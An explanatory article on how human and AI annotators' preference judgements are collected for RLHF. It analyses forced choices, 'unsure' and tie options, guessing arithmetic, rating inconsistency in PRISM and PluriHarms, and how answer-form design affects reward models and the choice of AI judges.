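# Forced choices and "unsure" options in preference data, and what high abstention rates show

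## How preference data are collected, and why the "unsure" option matters

Preference data are records of people's judgements about an AI model's outputs, most often about which of two responses to the same request is better. Developers use these records in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models towards qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. The judgements come from annotators, who are usually paid contractors. Many collection schemes require annotators to pick a winner for every pair, which survey researchers call forced choice. Other schemes allow abstention, which means annotators can decline to pick a winner and give an answer such as "tie", "unsure" or "cannot judge".

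Annotators abstain for different reasons. The two responses may be equally good, the pair may be hard for anyone to judge, the instructions may be vague, or the annotator may lack the knowledge or patience to decide. An "unsure" with no stated reason looks the same in each case, so the number of abstentions alone doesn't show why annotators abstained.

### From a prompt to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the pipeline that became standard. The team hired about 40 contractors as annotators to help turn GPT-3, OpenAI's general text predictor, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. First, annotators wrote example answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Next, annotators ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts,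 and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how much the annotators would like that response. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 without annotators involved. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

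In the second and third steps, annotators' opinions therefore affect the finished model only through the scores, which come only from the answers the form allowed. An annotator who struggled to choose between two responses leaves the same record as one who decided at a glance, if both chose the same one.

To save time, the team had each annotator rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a single prompt yields 6 to 36 comparisons. The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses are probably not all equally clear.

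The basic unit of preference data is still a pair of responses. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an easy example with two answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering, and the other says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Hard pairs are also common. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a screenshot in which ChatGPT offered its user two completions with very similar content, as an example of how noisy such data can be.

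The annotator can also be an AI judge, a language model that does the same job. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, AI feedback began as a disputed substitute for human feedback and became the default. One reason is cost, which Lambert estimates at $1 to $10 or more per prompt for a human preference and less than a cent for an AI one. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, however, and some of the more recent studies Lambert cites found that the best mix sends the hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI judges. The mix used for the latest models is not public. If this division of labour spreads, human annotators will see a growing share of pairs that they have reason to be unsure about.

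### The Bradley–Terry model

Training a reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then the logistic function σ of the difference between the scores:

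P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%.

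Training runs this rule in reverse, since the choices are known and the scores are not. For each pair the training procedure computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjusts the reward model to make the loss smaller. Take the gap of 1 again. If the annotator chose the higher-scoring response, the loss is about 0.31; if the annotator chose the other one, it is about 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly larger. In both cases the chosen response moves up relative to the rejected one. The formula has one slot for a winner and one for a loser, and an annotator who answers "I can't tell" has supplied neither.

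The probabilities also leave nothing for a third answer, since if A wins 73% of the time, B wins the other 27%. A difference of zero predicts that half of the answers will name A and half will name B. That prediction fits a pair of equally good responses, a pair that splits annotators into two firmly convinced camps, and a pair on a subject that none of them understands, so a difference of zero doesn't by itself express doubt.

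The 73% in the worked example measures something different from the 72.6% rate of agreement between annotators that Ouyang and colleagues report. If every pair had a gap of exactly 1, two annotators choosing independently would agree on only about 61% of pairs (0.73² + 0.27²). Real datasets mix easy pairs with close ones, and an agreement rate does not show which pairs felt close to the annotators.

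The first well-known system of this kind worked around this limitation. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors could answer left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The team counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together, and left "can't tell" pairs out of the database. Extended versions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties their own probability, but the basic model can only count an abstention as half a vote for each option or leave it out.

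The contractors' instructions show why there were two ways to abstain. In one task, the robot had to keep a pendulum upright. The team told contractors to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", where it had swung off the side of the screen. A tie means the annotator saw enough to compare the clips and found no difference, while "can't tell" means the annotator didn't see enough to compare them.

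### Comparing and rating, items and criteria

Instead of comparing responses, an annotator can rate a single response, for example from 1 to 5, without seeing an alternative. Lambert describes the common practice as training on comparisons and keeping ratings as supplementary data. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank responses and also give each one an overall quality score from 1 to 7. Ratings can also be forced, so that an annotator with no idea how good a response is must still enter a number. A 4 out of 7 may then mean that the response is of middling quality or that the annotator couldn't judge it.

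Comparisons often record how strongly an annotator prefers one response over the other. Lambert's *Lecture 8* compares two scales for this. One has five points, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. The other, from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, has eight points and no midpoint, so annotators must favor one response. Lambert sees allowing ties as a design choice that changes the data. Most teams discard the strength of preference before training and keep only which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected".

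In Lambert's 2023 *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, annotators compare two responses on a slider from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). Annotators who think the responses are tied must enter 4, a slight preference for A, or 5, a slight preference for B. If the ratings are then reduced to a winner and a loser, the tie becomes a win for one side and can't be distinguished from a real but slight preference. When a topic is unfamiliar, annotators may do some light research or skip the task, but they have no similar option when the responses seem equally good.

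An item is one thing to judge, either a prompt with one response or a prompt with a pair of responses. A criterion is the standard that the annotator has to apply, together with its written guidelines. In Lambert's instructions the criterion is helpfulness, explained as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". A criterion normally applies to thousands of items, and an item can be judged on several criteria. Ouyang and colleagues asked eleven yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it contained violent content and whether it gave harmful advice. An annotator might be certain about the violent content but unsure about the harmful advice. Every abstention therefore involves an annotator, an item and a criterion, and any of the three may be the reason for it.

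### The advice to offer "unsure", and what it leaves open

In *Position*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many answers in preference datasets do not express a preference at all. They support this with a taxonomy of answers and an analysis of two existing datasets. An appendix for practitioners lists five common failures of annotation projects. The fifth is requiring annotators to give a rating when they are unsure, since the rating may not reflect any preference. They recommend that projects include "unsure" or "cannot judge" options, avoid penalising annotators for using them, and track how often annotators do so, because "high rates may indicate ambiguous items or unclear criteria".

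The last part departs from some earlier practice. Christiano and colleagues offered "can't tell", but for the Atari games they asked contractors to "minimize" that answer unless truly confused. Given that instruction, some annotators will guess when they would otherwise have abstained, so the abstention rate will understate how often they were in doubt.

The sentence on high abstention rates is harder to act on because Ghafouri and colleagues do not define a high rate. They do propose cut-offs for inconsistent ratings: on a 100-point scale, two ratings of the same item by the same person are consistent if they are within 15 points of each other and inconsistent if they differ by more than 30. But they give no test for telling ambiguous items from unclear criteria, and no experiment in which only some annotators had an "unsure" option. Their evidence comes from ratings that people gave, so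 it cannot show what those people would have done with that option. Their formal notation allows for an annotator who has no preference, but it limits the recorded response to a binary choice or a number from 0 to 100. Their nine-step checklist also leaves the option out. The sentence on high rates is therefore a suggestion and not a finding, though none of this counts against their main argument, which is about consistency. The word "may" also allows for causes that the sentence does not mention, such as equal quality, missing expertise and low effort.

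Ambiguous items and unclear criteria need different fixes. An item is ambiguous if careful annotators who share a clear standard would still hesitate or disagree about it. It makes sense to set such an item aside, send it to more people, or accept that opinions on it will vary. A criterion is unclear if careful annotators cannot apply it or if they interpret it differently, and in that case the guidelines need rewriting. For abstract terms such as "helpful", Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete rubrics with examples, separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity, and interviews with annotators about how they understand the terms. They also describe a cycle in which a team collects a first batch of annotations, looks for problematic items and criteria, revises them and annotates again. The team identifies these problems from ratings that are inconsistent or change with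 framing, and from differing interpretations of a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how abstentions would fit into this cycle.

Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to skip prompts on which the task was very unclear, which removed those items without changing the standard for judging the rest. In the same project, they stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrates a protected class or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant.

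If a team discards pairs when the guidelines are at fault, it loses usable data and sends out the next batch under the same guidelines. But rewriting sound guidelines because of a handful of hard pairs changes the standard halfway through, so earlier answers are no longer consistent with later ones.

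## What a forced answer does to the data

Forcing annotators to choose when they cannot tell which response is better adds noise, which a team can average out by paying for more answers. It also does harm that is more serious because collecting more answers with the same form does not remove it.

### Guessing

Suppose a large group of annotators compares the same two responses, A and B. A share g of them cannot tell which is better and guess evenly, as if by tossing a coin. Among the others, a share p prefer A. The share of all answers that go to A is then

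q = (1 − g)p + g/2

Suppose 60% of the answers go to A, and guesses split evenly between the two options. If nobody guessed, 60% of the annotators preferred A. If half guessed, their guesses gave A 25 percentage points, and the other 35 came from the half who could tell, 70% of whom preferred A. If 80% guessed, their guesses gave A 40 points, and the remaining 20% of annotators all preferred A. Any guessing rate g from 0 to 80% fits the result with a suitable p, the share of annotators who could tell and preferred A among all who could tell, because there is one equation for two unknowns.

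Even if nobody guessed, a 60/40 split can arise in two ways. Each annotator may lean slightly towards A and would choose it six times out of ten, or 60% may be firmly convinced of A and 40% of B. A team might want to treat the first case as a near-tie, the second as a controversy, and a pair on which 80% guessed as one with a clear winner that few people can spot, but it can't tell these cases apart from the labels alone. Recruiting more annotators only makes the 60% estimate more precise. The margin of error falls from about ten points either way with a hundred answers to about one with ten thousand, but g remains unknown.

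Asking the same annotators again would help distinguish slight preferences, guesses and firm convictions, provided they had forgotten their first answers. Annotators who all lean 60% towards A repeat their answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 20% know the answer and 80% guess at random, the repeat rate is 60%. Firmly convinced annotators repeat their answer every time. However, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely contain two ratings of the same output by the same person. An "unsure" option would directly measure the share of annotators who are guessing, if they used it honestly.

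How much does even guessing matter? Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − g)(p − 1/2)

so even guesses shrink A's lead but never reverse it. The price is extra data. To identify the winner with the same confidence, a team needs roughly 1/(1 − g)² times as many answers, which is four times as many if half the annotators guess and 25 times as many if 80% do. The scores shrink too. The Bradley–Terry model turns a 60% share into a score gap of about 0.41. If half the annotators were guessing and had abstained instead, the 70% share among the rest would have produced a gap of about 0.85.

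Annotators guess more often on hard pairs than on easy ones, so shrinkage does more harm than it would if it affected every pair equally. For example, if one of two medical answers contains a dangerous error that only 10% of annotators notice, those annotators reject it and the others guess, so the sound answer gets 55% of the votes. In another pair, everyone can see that one response has neater formatting, and 80% prefer it. The resulting score gaps are about 0.2 for the medical error and 1.4 for the formatting. A reward model trained on these answers would treat neat formatting as about seven times as important as avoiding the error.

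Guesses are also unlikely to be true coin tosses. An annotator who can't judge the substance may go for the longer response, the more polished one or the one on the left. If guessers choose A with probability b, the formula becomes

q = (1 − g)p + gb

and the lead can now change hands. Suppose A is the longer response and only 40% of the annotators who can tell prefer it. Half of the group guesses, and the guessers pick the longer response 70% of the time. A gets 20 points from the annotators who can tell and 35 from the guessers, and wins with 55%. More annotators would only make the team more confident in the wrong winner.

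Position is the easiest of these habits to neutralise. If the software randomises which response appears on the left, a habit of clicking on the left helps A as often as B and adds only random noise. Shuffling doesn't correct for habits based on length or style, because those are properties of the response itself. Over thousands of pairs, random guesses cancel out, but a habit of choosing longer text creates a pattern that a reward model can learn. The language model trained on its scores will then tend to write longer answers. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't avoid this, since length, order and style sway those judges too.

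Variation in a person's answers can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to training in the same way on answers that reflect no preference, and on answers that change with the wording or the order of presentation, which are features a model should not learn.

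### Answers without opinions

The arithmetic so far assumes that annotators know when they are guessing. Work on surveys suggests that many people answer questions on which they have no view, without any sign of doubt. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion to measure. Researchers call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The answers don't predict people's later behavior or fit with their views on related matters. Being well informed only partly prevents this, because informed people also face questions they have never considered.

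In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case, the constructed preference. On his account, people often have no preference ready when asked, so they form one from whatever considerations stand out at that moment. The result depends on how the question is asked. People choose differently between treatments when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same. They may also choose A over B directly but rate B higher on a scale. This reversal matters for preference data because developers collect both comparisons and ratings and may treat them as measuring the same thing.

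Unlike a guess, a constructed preference carries some information. If an annotator marks an answer down as evasive today and praises it as balanced tomorrow, both judgements rest on real features of the answer. If the dataset records only one judgement, the annotator's view looks more settled than it is.

Ghafouri and colleagues build on these ideas to sort answers into four types, ordered roughly by how much they reveal about the annotator's values. A non-attitude reveals nothing. A constructed preference reveals something, but it may not carry over to other contexts. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as an annotator misunderstanding the scale or not reading the response. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, though one that may not have settled yet. Because the four types need different treatment, Ghafouri and colleagues reject the reply that a more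 elaborate statistical model of noise would handle them all together.

They sort answers into these types by checking for consistency. An annotator with a genuine preference should answer similarly when an item is repeated later, when the question is reworded, and when the pair is shown in reverse order. Their answers to items that involve the same value should also be consistent with each other. For choices between two options, they measure consistency over time as the share of repeated items on which the annotator gives the same answer twice, and they treat a share near 0.5 as a likely sign of non-attitudes. That reading calls for some caution because, by the arithmetic above, an annotator with a real but slight preference who chooses 60/40 on every pair would score 0.52. The test is much better at separating firm opinions from shaky ones than at separating weak opinions from none. Annotators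 who consistently interpret a criterion in their own way would also pass it easily.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues applied such tests to two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for AI models' responses in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The team used a language model that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of very similar items that the same annotator had scored. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's own scores. By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

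They also calculated an inconsistency rate for each annotator. The median was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, and they take this to mean that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent. The PRISM median calls for caution because it is far above the overall rate of 19.9%. Both figures can only be right if the less consistent half of the annotators supplied no more than about a third of the pairs. Many individual rates may therefore be based on only a few ratings, so a single odd score would change them a lot.

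The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a 15-point gap could be correct. The other three pairs are cleaner evidence because they asked for the same thing in different words. For these, 29% of the 281 differences exceeded 15 points and 16.7% exceeded 30. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording.

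PRISM allows a stricter test because some annotators scored exactly the same exchange more than once. The team found that 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had an identical prompt and an identical response from the same AI model. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the AI model replied with a greeting and an offer of help.

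The team classified each of the 44 cases by hand. They considered the kind of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether different standards could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such an exchange.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Cases | Average difference in score | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | Exclude, or give less weight |
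| Constructed preference | A view assembled on the spot | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | Fix the form, or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, not yet settled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues put the greeting in the first group because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They put a correct explanation of whether one can bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find) in the same group; one annotator had scored it 89 and 15. An AI model's neutral reply when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, which they classed as a constructed preference because a reader could see the reply as either balanced or evasive. The artifacts included a response that only repeated the user's prompt.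 Someone scored that response 47 the first time and 1 the second.

The 57% figure for non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent repeats, which the team selected because the scores were at least 15 points apart, not a share of all annotations in PRISM. The classification is also partly circular. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues cite this strong link between content and type as support for the taxonomy. But they considered content when assigning the types, and one of their reasons for calling an answer a non-attitude was that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The cases establish that people can give very different scores to an identical exchange, but the explanations for the differences rest on the coders' judgement.

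A simpler explanation is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items, and that they vary with wording and type of content, which carelessness alone would not predict. This is a good argument against blaming the whole pattern on a few careless workers, but it is less convincing for the greetings. Most of the non-attitudes occurred on exchanges that were easy to assess, where annotators had little reason to think hard. A bored but usually reliable annotator could pass every attention check and still rate a "Hello" carelessly. In such cases, low effort and the lack of an opinion may produce the same scores.

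Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that AI judges give inconsistent scores to the same item from one run to the next, so a single AI score can also hide instability.

The instability can change what a team concludes from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators at the median level of inconsistency and found that the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

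Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators judge more permissively, so their inconsistency is not symmetric noise. The same pattern could arise in other ways. Random scores average about 50, so if careful annotators put most of these prompts above 50, random answers alone would look permissive. An annotator who gives nearly everything 100 will also be consistent. The 18.6% change in verdicts may not all be due to inconsistency either, because some close verdicts would change if any sizeable group of annotators were removed. Still, a change in nearly one verdict in five is large for a safety dataset, and it shows that the verdicts depend heavily on whose answers are counted. It remains unsettled which set of verdicts is better, and the paper leaves open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

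The findings show that forced numerical ratings can be unstable, but not that an "unsure" option would help, because none of these annotators had one.

### Lost information

A forced choice can distort the response of even an attentive annotator who has concluded that more than one answer is reasonable. For example, whether a joke is toxic may depend on who tells it and to whom. An annotator who has only the text might think both "yes" and "no" are defensible but have to choose one.

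Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, turn this into a mathematical model. They start from the response set, which is the set of all answers an annotator considers reasonable for an item. For a yes/no question there are three possible sets: only "yes", only "no", or both. Response-set elicitation means asking annotators to tick every reasonable answer instead of selecting one. The model then describes how response sets become forced answers:

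O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* lists the share of annotators who, on careful reflection, hold each response set. The error matrix E gives the probability that an annotator who holds one set will report another, for example by overlooking an answer they would have accepted on a second look. The selection matrix F gives the probability that an annotator with a given set will choose each answer when the form allows only one. O is the resulting distribution of forced answers, and it is the only part of the equation that a normal dataset contains.

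Suppose that annotators who accept both answers choose between them evenly. The selection matrix is then:

| Forced answer | Accepts only "yes" | Accepts only "no" | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Forced answers can be identical for two groups of annotators with different views. For example, two groups judge whether a comment is toxic, and neither makes errors. In the first, 60% accept only "yes" and 40% accept only "no", so the forced answers are 60% "yes" and 40% "no". In the second, 20% accept only "yes" and 80% accept both answers. Half of that 80% choose "yes" and half choose "no", so the forced answers are again 60% "yes" (20% + 40%) and 40% "no".

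The two groups' opinions are very different. In the first group, 60% of annotators consider "toxic" a reasonable description of the comment. In the second, all of them do, and 80% would also accept "not toxic". Suppose a platform hides any comment that at least 70% of people consider it reasonable to call toxic. It should leave this comment up if people hold the first group's opinions and hide it if they hold the second group's, but the forced answers don't show which opinions they hold.

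Errors also distort the data. If a tenth of the annotators in the second group who would accept both answers overlook "no" and report only "yes", the share with only "yes" grows from 20% to 28%, and the share with both shrinks from 80% to 72%. When forced to choose, half of that 72% pick "yes", which brings the total to 64%. Someone who sees only that total cannot tell how much of it comes from opinion, oversight or the need to choose.

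The numbers are the same as in the example with 80% guessing, because in both cases a large group has no reason to pick one side over the other. But unlike people who guess out of ignorance or carelessness, the people here have a definite view, that both answers are acceptable, and the form can't record it. The model also allows them to choose one answer more often than the other, just as b allowed for uneven guesses. If most people who accept both answers click "no" to be lenient, the last column of the selection matrix might be 0.2 and 0.8.

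Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without errors, forced answers determine the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that each possible response set has its own answer. A yes/no question is not fully specified, because it has two answers for three possible sets (yes, no or both). Adding "maybe" makes it fully specified if the instructions tell annotators to choose "maybe" whenever both other answers are reasonable. A "tie" option can do the same for pairs of responses. Without such an instruction, the extra option is not enough, because some annotators who find both answers reasonable would still pick one.

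On the code page for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Luke Guerdan explains that collecting many forced answers per item does not solve the problem. The full distribution of forced answers is more informative than the majority answer, but it doesn't show who would have accepted both answers, because that information is lost when each rater has to pick one.

### How the loss affects the choice of an AI judge

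Developers often use people's forced answers to choose an AI judge. They have several annotators label each item, treat the most common label as correct, and select the AI judge that matches it most often. This can go wrong when people and AI judges have different habits in choosing between acceptable answers.

Suppose every annotator thinks a set of comments could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic, but they all choose "not toxic" when forced. One AI judge also accepts both answers, but chooses "toxic" when forced. Another accepts only "not toxic". Measured against the forced answers, the first judge is always wrong and the second is always right, even though the first accepts exactly the same answers as the annotators. If a platform wants to hide everything that people could reasonably call toxic, the second judge is the worse choice, because it would leave these comments up.

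*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) tested nine commercial language models as candidate judges on 11 real rating tasks, comparing selection by agreement with forced answers to selection by agreement with response sets. In the final version of the paper, the judges chosen by forced answers performed up to 31% worse (earlier drafts give somewhat different figures). In an example on the project's code page, OpenAI's o3-mini is the best judge by the response-set standard but only fourth by the usual standard. Newer models have since overtaken o3-mini, but the mismatch arises with any models when people and judges settle open questions differently.

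"Worse" refers to performance on two tasks, filtering a system's outputs and estimating how many of them have some property, such as toxicity. Filtering is measured by how often the judge makes the same decision as people about which outputs to allow. Both tasks depend on a threshold the developer sets for what share of people must consider a label reasonable before it applies.

The main weakness of the experiments is the human data. The existing datasets contained only forced answers from people, so Guerdan and colleagues could ask the AI judges for response sets but had to reconstruct those of the annotators. They did this with a single number for each task, β, which is the probability that someone who chose the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. If 40% of annotators say "toxic" and β is 0.3, then 30% of the other 60% would have accepted "toxic"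 too. The share who consider it reasonable therefore rises from 40% to 58%, which changes the verdict if the threshold is 50%.

The team did not know the true value of β for people, so they tried a range of values based on what they had measured in the AI judges. The 31% is an upper figure, calculated from simulated human opinions and existing forced answers. Forced answers can lead a developer to choose a much worse judge if people's unrecorded opinions resemble those the team assumed, but the figure doesn't measure how often that happens. The model also assumes that annotators with the same response set all choose between the answers in the same way, which real people may not do. It covers only tasks with separate answer options, so it doesn't apply directly to 100-point ratings like those in PRISM.

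A developer who already has forced answers can check this by collecting a small set of ratings in which people give both a forced answer and a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. According to lguerdan, about 100 such ratings are enough to reconstruct the missing distribution reasonably well. For new data, annotators can give response sets from the start. With only two or three options, this may be easier than choosing one, though longer lists may take more time, and the burden on annotators needs more study. Occasional mistakes in the response sets do little harm when the aim is to rank AI judges, since all the judges are compared against the same flawed human data.

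Response sets do not cover every kind of doubt. An annotator who ticks both "yes" and "no" is saying that both answers are reasonable. One who doesn't understand a medical question can't judge whether that is true, and would still need a way to decline to answer.

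## Designing the option: what an "unsure" answer can mean

A single "unsure" button lets annotators avoid guessing, but it combines at least six different situations under one label. A team that wants to act on abstentions has to decide in advance which of these situations its form will distinguish.

### Six reasons for the same click

The simplest reason to choose "unsure" is that the two responses are equally good or equally bad. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, both responses may be Canberra, or both may be Sydney. Neither pair has a better response, but only the Sydney pair shows a model error.

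A difference may also exist but be too small to see. Some pairs in the human comparisons collected for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, differed only in punctuation.

Sometimes each response is better in a different respect. For example, one bread recipe is complete but two pages long, while the other fits on a phone screen but leaves out the oven temperature. The annotator sees that the recipes differ a lot but can't decide which is better.

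An annotator may answer "unsure" because they lack expertise or context. For example, an annotator with no medical training may not know which of two responses is right about whether a patient can take ibuprofen with a certain blood-pressure drug. If the user asked for a shorter version of an attached letter, an annotator who cannot open the attachment cannot check the responses against the original.

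An annotator may answer "unsure" because the criterion is unclear. For example, a user asks for an angry resignation letter. One response supplies it, and the other advises waiting a day and offers a polite draft. If the only criterion in the guidelines is "more helpful", the annotator doesn't know whether to reward following the request or giving good advice.

An annotator may also choose "unsure" to save effort. Someone who is paid a fixed fee per pair and shown two 2,000-word comparisons of mortgages may click "unsure" after ten seconds, although a careful reader would have found a serious mistake in one of them.

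The line between a trade-off and an unclear criterion is blurry, because a guideline that ranks completeness above brevity would settle the recipe pair. Christiano and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for their simulated robots. Contractors comparing clips of the Hopper robot had to favour the clip in which it moved further to the right or, if the distances were roughly equal, the one in which it was higher. They also had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips of it. Tie-breaking rules and a little training remove some reasons for abstaining.

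### What the main designs keep apart

| Design | What it keeps apart | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One "tie" or "unsure" button | Choices and abstentions | All six reasons |
| "Both good" and "both bad" | Acceptable and unacceptable pairs | Equal quality, tiny differences and trade-offs |
| Graded scale with a weak middle | Strong and faint preferences | Faint preferences and every kind of doubt |
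| "Tie" and "cannot judge" | Level comparisons and comparisons the annotator could not make | Missing expertise, unclear criteria and low effort |
| Skip button | Nothing, unless the software logs skips | All reasons for skipping |
| Confidence rating beside a forced choice | Sure and unsure choices | The reasons for low confidence |
| Separate answer for each criterion | Trade-offs and equal quality | Missing expertise and low effort |
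| Flag with a stated reason | Faulty items and doubtful annotators | Any reason missing from the list |

### Ties and rejections

The form Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 offered "tie" and "can't tell" as separate answers, a distinction many later forms don't make. But contractors had to choose "can't tell" both when they didn't understand what was happening in a clip and when they found it hard to evaluate, so a confused contractor and one facing a close decision could give the same answer.

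Some current projects have gone back to a single tie option and collect the reasons for ties separately. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), annotators pick the more helpful or harmless of two responses or indicate a tie. In a second stage, they revisit their annotations and explain how they understood the conversation, evaluated the responses and reached a judgement. The explanation can reveal why someone chose a tie, but the annotator has to go through each pair twice.

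Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, divides ties in another way. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one button for each model and two for unsure users, "tie" and "both are bad". Users who can't decide may also keep chatting until they can pick a winner. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* still treats the two kinds of abstention as separate outcomes after a redesign of the site.

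"Both are bad" looks like a kind of tie, but it can conceal a clear preference. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model the vote with a threshold r, the quality that an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. A voter who perceives qualities q(A) and q(B) rejects both when

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

Suppose a voter's threshold for an acceptable answer, r, is 6 on a ten-point scale, and answers A and B are worth 5 and 2. The voter clearly prefers A but still clicks "both are bad" because neither answer reaches r.

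Votes on the site fit this account. Chen and colleagues studied about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of ties stayed flat, so the increase came from votes that would otherwise have named a winner. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues found that changes in the prompts, the models and the interface did not account for the rise, and concluded that voters had become harder to please. A "both are bad" vote therefore depends on the voter's standard as well as on the pair, and that standard can change over time.

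Scale AI dropped the plain tie. In its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, the options are "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad". These options separate the Canberra pair from the Sydney pair, but users have to call two mediocre answers either good or bad. Neither Scale AI's form nor Arena's has a button for someone who can't judge. This matters less on sites where people compare answers to their own questions than it does for paid annotators, who compare answers to other people's questions.

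Data processing can erase a distinction that the voting form recorded. ehalit's forum thread *Human level representation?* includes rating code for Chatbot Arena that gives each model half a point for either a tie or "both bad". The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* database codes a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), the team removed all ties from the web-development votes before release. Anyone who uses such data needs to know which buttons the voters had and how their answers were processed.

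### Graded scales

Other forms keep the forced choice and also ask how strong the preference is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators choose one of two responses and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label covers both annotators who checked the responses and found them almost identical and annotators who had no idea which was better.

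The choices in that lowest grade carried little information. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the same response as the annotator in 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement would be low if the responses were almost equally good, but also if annotators didn't know which was better, so we can't tell from this figure which was more common.

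Meta handled unacceptable responses better than Chatbot Arena, where a voter who rejects both answers can't also say which was worse. Meta's safety annotators chose the response they preferred and also recorded whether only that response was safe, both were safe or both were unsafe. Pairs marked both unsafe made up 35% of the safety data, and annotators still chose a preferred response in each one.

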